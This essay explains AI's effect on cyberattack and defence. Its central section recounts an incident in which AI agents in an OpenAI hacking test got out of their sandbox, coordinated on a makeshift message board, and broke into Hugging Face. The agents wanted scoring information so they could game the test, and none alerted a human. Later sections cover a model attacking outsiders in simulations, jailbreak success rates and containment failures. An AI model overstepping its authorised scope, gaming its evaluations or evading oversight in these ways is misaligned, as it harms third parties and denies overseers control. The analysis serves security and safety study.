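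So far, AI has greatly reduced the skill needed by attackers who will rob any company with a weak password. There is only weak evidence that it can replace the skill needed to attack a particular, well-defended company. That could change quickly, because the attackers in these cases weren't using the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models. The AWS attacker failed largely because a person had to adapt the AI's plans, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra, given only a goal, adapted its own plans on AISI's Zero Energy range. Someone with unrestricted access to a model like that might not need to know how to debug an exploit.

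Such a person would still have to avoid arrest, and AI doesn't seem to have made these attackers much more careful. The AWS attacker kept victims' data unencrypted on a public server. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates, who had run an automated search for passwords in 1.8 million Android apps, left some of their own passwords exposed.

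## Attacks that AI agents began on their own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known vulnerability and must build a working exploit. To prove that the exploit works, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test.

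Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents help them read the records of about 1,300 runs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. They didn't investigate how the agents had learned to behave this way in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI alone.

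### Two months of warnings

The trouble began with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI hadn't meant it to be. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that agents could install. It failed, but happened to leave a file in the store. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note there asking other agents to upload it if they found it. More agents found these notes and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board.

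By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the store, and an internal team had noticed. A month later, agents taking the ExploitGym test used a zero-day to make themselves administrators of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on duty traced the alarm to the test and the message board, but advised that the test didn't have to stop.

The agents then used the store so heavily that it broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of its incident response still didn't realise that the agents had been working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or didn't act on them.

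### The break-in

On 8 July, agents escaped the rebuilt test environment and reached the internet. That evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board in the store. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

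On 10 July, an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its secrets, including credentials for the company's internal systems. Hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

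Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private collections of source code and copied some private datasets. They also changed one of the company's private code projects and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never reached the released software.

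The agents used ordinary online services as relays. Each service worked roughly as designed, but nobody had expected them to be combined this way. The agents fetched information through a public tool for testing web requests and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. They broke into a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal, and launched parts of the attack from there. They kept stolen credentials and other files in a stranger's account at a storage company. To control the captured servers, they posted instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, where the servers picked them up and left the results.

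Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's records of the attack. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, which works out to around 160 actions an hour. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

Most of the attacking agents had stopped by then. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many runs ended at the same time, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, and METR couldn't find out why. The attack might have gone much further if those runs had continued, so it would be a mistake to credit Hugging Face's defences alone for ending it.

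Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alarm led its staff to stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face was investigating. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

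This case is better evidence of ability than Zero Energy in one respect, because the target was a real company whose staff were trying to keep intruders out. OpenAI calls Hugging Face's systems hardened, which seems generous given that the attack began with credentials anyone could have found. However, the agents did need new vulnerabilities and considerable ingenuity to get from those credentials to administrator access.

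### What the agents wanted

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR found that they already had the right answers. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Many hoped Hugging Face's private data would show how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

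There was no such check in OpenAI's version of the test. Any of these agents could have submitted the calculated flag and passed.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
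| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30. These figures are rough because the researchers had little time to check the classifications and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for their analysis. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

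A selfish wish for a high score doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then concluded that its own chances were already close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks they carried this habit over to channels it hadn't approved. That would explain why agents took orders from strangers on a message board, but METR didn't test this.

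### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI partly blames its own training, which sometimes rewarded shortcuts that the developers hadn't noticed. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test copy of a social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. It received a reward for this. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

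The model was also unusually persistent. OpenAI wants persistence because long tasks require it, but an agent that keeps going after trying every legitimate approach has only illegitimate ones left. Agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them.

This persistence was unlikely to help on many ExploitGym tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700)).

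According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, and some of those unsolved tasks may still be possible. Perhaps some of the recorded solutions reached the flag by another route, in which case an honest agent would have had to abandon those tasks.

After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its assignment while taking ExploitGym. With the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls this result preliminary, and "could" suggests that the fall was smaller in some conditions. Still, the result fits Järviniemi and colleagues' finding that Mythos 5 usually stopped attacking an outsider when its notes contained an explicit prohibition.

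A hundredfold fall would be a large improvement, but it might not have prevented the break-in. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven of the 700 would have remained, and a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers. But each of the seven would have had far fewer other agents to share discoveries with. OpenAI also says its product filters would have flagged the dangerous parts of the test, so an ordinary customer's agents would have faced another obstacle.

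### GPT-6 Astra in simulations

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The company had compared the two in a simulation based on its own employees' programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, or about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

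Some of the flagged actions closely resemble those of the salesperson's agent at Tarn. Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, it altered a script to bypass a safeguard. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol, though it received fewer flags overall.

On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The simulated victims maintained open-source software, as did the programmer whom Mythos 5 had tried to deceive in July. The simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a similar tendency.

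Other tests give much lower rates. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, cites a set of simulated hacking challenges in which Astra pursued unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), down from 60 of 499 (12%) in an earlier configuration. The rate at which Astra attacks outsiders therefore depends on the test. A simulation that includes a tempting third-party target will produce more attacks than one that doesn't, and neither resembles the average customer's request.

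OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right. Astra may have learned to avoid situations like the ones in which OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, without learning to leave outsiders alone in general. Or AISI's simulations may have been unconvincing enough that Astra treated the victims as part of the game. OpenAI accepts that finding no failures in its tests doesn't prove the model will be reliable elsewhere. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so halving the number of serious lapses wouldn't necessarily halve the harm.

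### A badly built test or a decision to attack

The Hugging Face case can be read as an engineering failure. On this reading, the fault lies mainly with the people who built the test, because the agents did what it pushed them towards. OpenAI told thousands of persistent agents to hack something, gave many of them impossible tasks, turned off the filters, and connected them all to a store it already knew to be vulnerable. Willison had made a similar point about AISI's July incident. In its account of that incident, OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

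OpenAI partly agrees with this view. It attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, long runs, and messages from other agents that drew the agents away from their goal. The 100-fold fall is the best evidence for this view, because the same kind of model behaved very differently under different instructions.

But the agents weren't confused about what OpenAI had asked for. It had told them to use only the specified vulnerability, and METR found none that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. One of them continued anyway, on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

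A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another had a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers. It decided against doing either because of the ethical risk, but kept using its other stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and politely request access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Their restraint seems inconsistent, since these agents were willing to steal a company's credentials but not to email a researcher.

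No agent alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six that considered it, and some of those dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't their task or because they saw no easy way to do it.

If the test caused this behaviour, it should occur mostly in hacking tests and nearly disappear once developers remove impossible tasks, isolate their agents properly and state the rules. If the agents have instead learned to put finishing a task ahead of other people's boundaries, they should also behave this way in unrelated work whenever they can't finish a task by permitted means. Agents that are better at hacking should then do more damage, even if they are no more inclined to cross those boundaries.

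The training records support the second prediction. The agents that tried to break out during a spreadsheet task, or took over a machine to change the time on a post, had no instructions to hack anything. Neither did ROME when it mined cryptocurrency. The problem also occurs in hacking tests other than ExploitGym. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, although cheating on a test is usually much less serious than breaking into a company.

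It is also doubtful that the circumstances are "rare". OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, given the scale of its training and the faults in its systems. Offices have the same problem. Tarn's salesperson unintentionally gave the office agent a task it had no legitimate way to finish.

The bad test explains why the attack happened that week and got so far, but not why so many agents went ahead after recognising that they shouldn't. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to CyberScoop, it called the break-in as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend) as of security.

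On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the Hugging Face case as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only certain serious events that happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". On a plain reading, a company whose agents attacked a third party during a test might not have to report it.

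### Harmful means to an assigned goal

The Hugging Face case only partly supports the idea that an AI might attack for its own goal. The agents chose the victim and the methods, but OpenAI had given them the goal of passing a test. They were much more like the salesperson's agent at Tarn than an AI with a private plan.

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like power-seeking. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample wanted shared computers or credentials, and some valued general capabilities because these might be useful to the group later. We would expect this from Muehlhauser and Bostrom's argument about resources, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to attack. It assigned agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the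 break-in, although its run also ended soon afterwards.

These cases also don't rule out that the agents wanted power. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and an agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to collect credentials too.

Access that an agent gains for one task can remain usable after the task is over. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store. They used these to become administrators of the store, as the earlier agents had, without having to repeat the original break-in. They then took control of a group of OpenAI's own machines.

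## What defenders can do and what still stops AI attackers

OpenAI owned the software store that those agents took over, so it could have removed the leftover keys before anyone used them. Defenders often have this sort of advantage, since they control the system, can search its code before releasing it, and can watch their own network. But an attacker needs only one open route, so the defender has to close them all.

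### One way in, several chances to get caught

Suppose Tarn's network has 100 possible ways in, and each independently has a 99% chance of having been closed. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But an attacker who gets in still has to find the contractor's password, reach the engineer's workstation and send out the drawings. If Tarn has a 30% chance of catching the attacker at each of five such steps, the attacker gets past all five only 17% of the time (0.7^5). The chance of losing the drawings is then about 11%.

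Tarn could bring that down to 1.6% by fixing 90% of its remaining vulnerabilities. It could do almost as well, at 2%, by raising its chance of catching the attacker at each step from 30% to 50%, because an intruder who gets inside has to avoid being caught at every step.

AI now makes it practical for attackers to search carefully for weaknesses in a company as small as Tarn. Defenders can use AI to search too, but they can only go first with software that hasn't been released. With old open-source code, which anyone can read, both sides are starting at about the same time. A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the new code with the old shows where the vulnerability was. ExploitBench gives the agent this information, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it.

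AI may help defenders more with watching the network. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists detecting and investigating threats as one of three defensive uses, along with hardening systems and automating the response. An AI monitor could read every login record at Tarn, which no forty-person company would pay someone to do, and notice the contractor's account logging in from the bookkeeper's laptop. Astra's weak evasion scores suggest that an AI intruder would leave such traces. But an alarm only helps if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about the ExploitGym agents, and the staff on duty let the test continue.

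According to a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, if both sides have comparable tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, namely niche skills, operations that combine computers with physical action, and insiders. For example, a rival who couldn't hack Tarn could still bribe the contractor.

### The price of a break-in

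On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168. Suppose a criminal pays that much for each attempt on a real company and 10% of attempts succeed. Each breach would then cost $1,680 on average ($168 / 0.1). The 10% is invented because the model's perfect success rate came from a range with no security team. For a 95% chance of at least one breach, the criminal would need to budget for 29 attempts, or $4,872.

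Even that is far less than the extortion demands of 2025, most of which were between $75,000 and $500,000. But the criminal also has to avoid detection, turn the breach into money and stay out of prison. The table adds these requirements one at a time, again with invented figures.

| Assumption added | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 10% of attempts get in | $1,680 per breach |
| Victims catch half the intruders before they take anything | $3,360 per theft |
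| One victim in five pays | $16,800 per payment |
| Each attempt carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of arrest, which the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid | $116,800 per payment |

A criminal who collects $75,000 from each paying victim loses money once the risk of arrest is counted as a cost. Halving the price of the AI would cut the criminal's total cost by only 7%, whereas doubling the risk of arrest would raise it by 86%. As AI gets cheaper, attacks will depend more on the costs that victims, banks and police can influence.

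This works much less well against some attackers. A government's hackers don't expect to be arrested at home, and an agent that attacks unasked has no reason to fear prison. AI can also reduce the work an attack takes. Zhuo and colleagues point out that criminals used to rely on generic schemes such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim took too much work. An agent can read everything it steals and look for whatever that victim would pay most to protect.

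The $168 figure understates the current cost for most criminals, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. It also leaves out servers, scaffolding and the effort of getting an account. But a criminal using a stolen account pays nothing for the model.

### More flaws found than fixed

There is good evidence that AI helps defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one Firefox release.

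AI can help defenders find weaknesses in their own code for little money. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine public bodies used AI to search their published code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting the time of the staff who checked them. In one important service, an outsider could run their own commands by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change, because the usual protections covered proposals from strangers but not comments on them. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

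The record is much worse for open-source software, where fixes often depend on volunteers. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for the company's own searches up to 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
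| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings Anthropic reported. Of the findings that were checked, 94% were real, so false alarms aren't the main reason for the low figure, although 3,225 reports went out unchecked. Some patches may be missing from the count because maintainers don't always announce them, and some reports were recent. But Anthropic said in May that serious vulnerabilities took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

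Companies that used Anthropic's scanning product on their own code fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. AI can evidently help write patches quickly, so delays in patching open-source software seem to come mostly from a shortage of people to check and approve the patches.

Users then have to install the patch, as Tarn failed to do with its document reader. Suppose Tarn installs updates every 30 days and patches come out at random times. If attackers need 21 days to turn a patch into an exploit, Tarn is exposed for an average of 1.4 days per vulnerability. If AI cuts that to one day, the average rises to 14 days on the same update schedule.

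There will also be far more patches to install. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the UK's NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a wave of them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November the Linux kernel's developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, thinks the long-term effect could be good if suppliers use AI to find and fix weaknesses throughout a product's life. Schneier made a similar prediction in 2021, including a dangerous period before the benefits arrive.

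### Proving that a program can't crash

Patching removes vulnerabilities one at a time, and nobody knows how many are left. Formal verification tries to rule out a whole class of them by proving mathematically that a program matches a precise description of how it should behave. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says that memory errors make up 70% of all security vulnerabilities. That figure is probably too high for software in general, but Microsoft and Google have reported similar shares for some of their own large programs.

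Until recently, such proofs took too long for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Comparing the two projects exaggerates the improvement, because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does in every situation, which is much more than proving that software doesn't crash.

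The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that each exercise part of a library. They turned each test into a mathematical claim that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof of the claim, and a proof checker called Rocq verified every step. A fuzzer could never try all the possible inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

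Rocq rejects any proof with a faulty step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. People still have to trust that the claim being proved is the one they intended and that the mathematical model of the computer is accurate. The proofs are about the compiled program, which is what the machine runs, so a mistake in the compiler can't undermine them.

The guarantee is still narrow. It covers 239 test programs, not everything the libraries can do, and doesn't extend to larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could prove anything, so the proof doesn't help users who still have the old version. The proof also assumes a RISC-V chip, while most laptops and servers use other kinds. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86 chips, which are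 far more common. The companies behind it believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

A login page that lets everybody in could still pass a proof that only rules out crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs like this one break implicit rules about how software should work. Formal verification can rule them out too, but somebody first has to write the rules down, and may forget one.

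Hardware can break the assumptions behind a correct proof. For example, proofs typically assume that memory keeps whatever the program stored there, and Rowhammer can violate that assumption. A program that never crashes can also leak a secret key through its timing.

Formally verifying Tarn's document reader would probably have stopped the exploit in the fake invoice, if the exploit relied on a memory error, but it wouldn't have stopped the attacker from phoning the help desk and asking for a password. Still, attackers who have to deceive people because the software is sound can't practise on their own copy of the target, and AI attackers are strongest when they can practise that way.

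### Safeguards on the models

AI companies can also try to keep the strongest models away from attackers. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public. In September, OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra, but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders would get those abilities later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

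Vetting gives defenders a head start, but it favours large organisations. Tarn would benefit mainly through its suppliers, if they looked for and patched vulnerabilities in the products it uses. Filters also hinder defenders, because a defender looking for a vulnerability may type the same request as an attacker. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at launch.

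OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through was about a fifth as large.

But an 8.5% chance of getting an answer is high if an attacker can keep trying. Eight independent attempts would give about a 51% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.915^8). Real attempts aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works once may work again and one that fails may keep failing. An intrusion also takes many requests, and each has to get past OpenAI's classifiers as well as the model's refusals. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts can make later ones harder.

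Refusals don't help much when an agent attacks unasked, because nobody has made a suspicious request. For these cases, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop the task if the model seems to exceed its authority. OpenAI also tested models on the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a setup where they could attack the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the test closely resembled the incident OpenAI had just been trying to prevent, and AISI later found Astra attacking simulated outsiders in other settings.

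Developers of open-weight models can't rely on these safeguards, but they can try to make a model worse at hacking by removing attack material from its training data. Suppose this cut a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The model would fail twice as often on a single try, but with three independent tries at each task it would still succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.2^3).

Zhuo and colleagues argue that removing examples of attacks from a model's training data doesn't remove its ability to carry them out. A model that can program and reason about systems can work out many attacks for itself, and an agent with internet access can look up what its training left out. Someone with the model's weights could also train it further on attack material. Filtering the data may delay attackers and deter casual ones, but it probably won't stop anyone determined.

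Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build their own attacking agents, keep them inside audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. Defenders do need to know what attacking agents can do, but containing them is harder than the recommendation suggests. Five months after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

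### Patching within hours

On 1 December, after both Astra models had beaten Zero Energy, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice. Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)", and monitor it continuously. They should plan to replace or remove internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor, and assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC also recommends tested backups, incident response practice, and passkeys, a form of login with no password to steal.

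KBY Technologies notes that none of this advice is new, which is part of why it is good. It works even if nobody predicts what an AI will try. If Tarn had required a passkey for the contractor's account, the password in the setup file would have been useless to any intruder, however clever.

Patching within hours is the hardest part. Small companies often have nobody on duty at night, and a bad update can stop production. Patching quickly is also a security risk, because attackers sometimes tamper with updates. A company that installed every new version immediately would have been among the first to get the XZ Utils backdoor.

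The NCSC cautions that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it says it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but they would still have to respond in time.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will depend heavily on how fast people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption tends to be much slower than technical progress. Their policy advice centres on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

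The patching figures support the view that organisations change slowly, since Claude found vulnerabilities far faster than maintainers could fix them. This slowness is reassuring only when the organisation adopting AI is the one that could do harm. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while Tarn may take months to replace its gateway. For a while, slow institutional change may therefore hurt defenders much more than attackers.

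The argument is stronger about what happens after a break-in. Anthropic describes a case in which an attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get a $1.5 million transfer. The bank still had a chance to catch the fraud after the break-in, and it did so with help from Mythos Preview, stopping the payment.

British financial authorities are asking for similar resilience. In a joint statement, the FCA (the financial regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury tell firms that they should be able to recover quickly, and suggest automated defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a separate government programme for AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks.

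Martin reports that in early November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being discovered. This fits the view that capability alone doesn't decide the outcome. But it may only mean that few criminals had the strongest models yet, or that victims hadn't noticed the intruders.

Resilience protects much better against disruption than against theft. With tested backups, Tarn could recover from ransomware in days, but backups wouldn't help if a rival obtained its drawings. To limit theft, Tarn would have to keep more of its secrets off connected machines, as it already does with the calibration data, which would make them harder for its engineers to use.

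## How soon: trends and forecasts

How long Tarn can put off replacing its gateway depends partly on how fast AI is getting better at hacking. The most common measure of AI's progress here is the time horizon, which METR developed for software work and AISI applies to hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a chosen reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, warns that the horizon also isn't how long an agent can work unattended.

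AISI tests models on a set of self-contained hacking challenges. It timed human experts on over a third of the challenges and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out how the models' success rates fall as the tasks get longer. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose a model's success rate on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. The rate is 80% when t is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Real curves can be steeper or shallower, but comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon is always a mistake.

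Human time is also only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an AI. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that take people hours. The challenges are small and have no defenders, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model could do whatever a professional intruder does in a working day.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months using only the period since late 2024, by which time models that reason step by step before answering had appeared. When any one model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

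The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach 45 minutes after one year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would reach about two hours at the slower rate and more than nine at the faster one.

Others have made similar estimates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes results from five benchmarks that Peters first shared in June 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research with ten professional security experts. AISI calculated a rate from METR's data on software tasks.

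| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Peters | up to June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's software tasks | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

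AISI and Lyptus both found faster growth when they looked only at recent models, so the acceleration probably isn't specific to one set of tasks. But these studies all use versions of METR's method, so any fault in it would affect them all.

Estimates of the horizon itself agree much less than estimates of its growth rate. Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes in June 2025, while AISI put it at over an hour by the middle of that year. At Peters's growth rate, a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of progress. He gave the models a single attempt and says his estimates of human times had clear limitations. The growth rates therefore seem more trustworthy than any one horizon estimate, but a forecast of when AI will manage a week-long task needs both a growth rate and a current horizon.

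### When the test runs out

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI said in May 2026 that it couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Part of the problem is that AISI's test had become too easy. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, so measuring it requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. On this test, a model with a 13-hour horizon would score about the same as one with a 13-week horizon.

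Six tasks is also a small sample. A model that could reliably solve only 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks would still have about a 26% chance (0.8^6) of being able to solve six picked at random.

Extrapolation depends on the latest models, but the test can't measure their horizons reliably. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of omitting models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable figures out of the trend, but it also removes the best models, so the trend may not show a recent acceleration.

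Models with similar scores on a saturated test can still differ greatly in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, but on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, partly avoids this problem by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, some of them new and harder, into one index. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier comparisons had made the two models look equal, partly because both were close to the maximum score on the older tests and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

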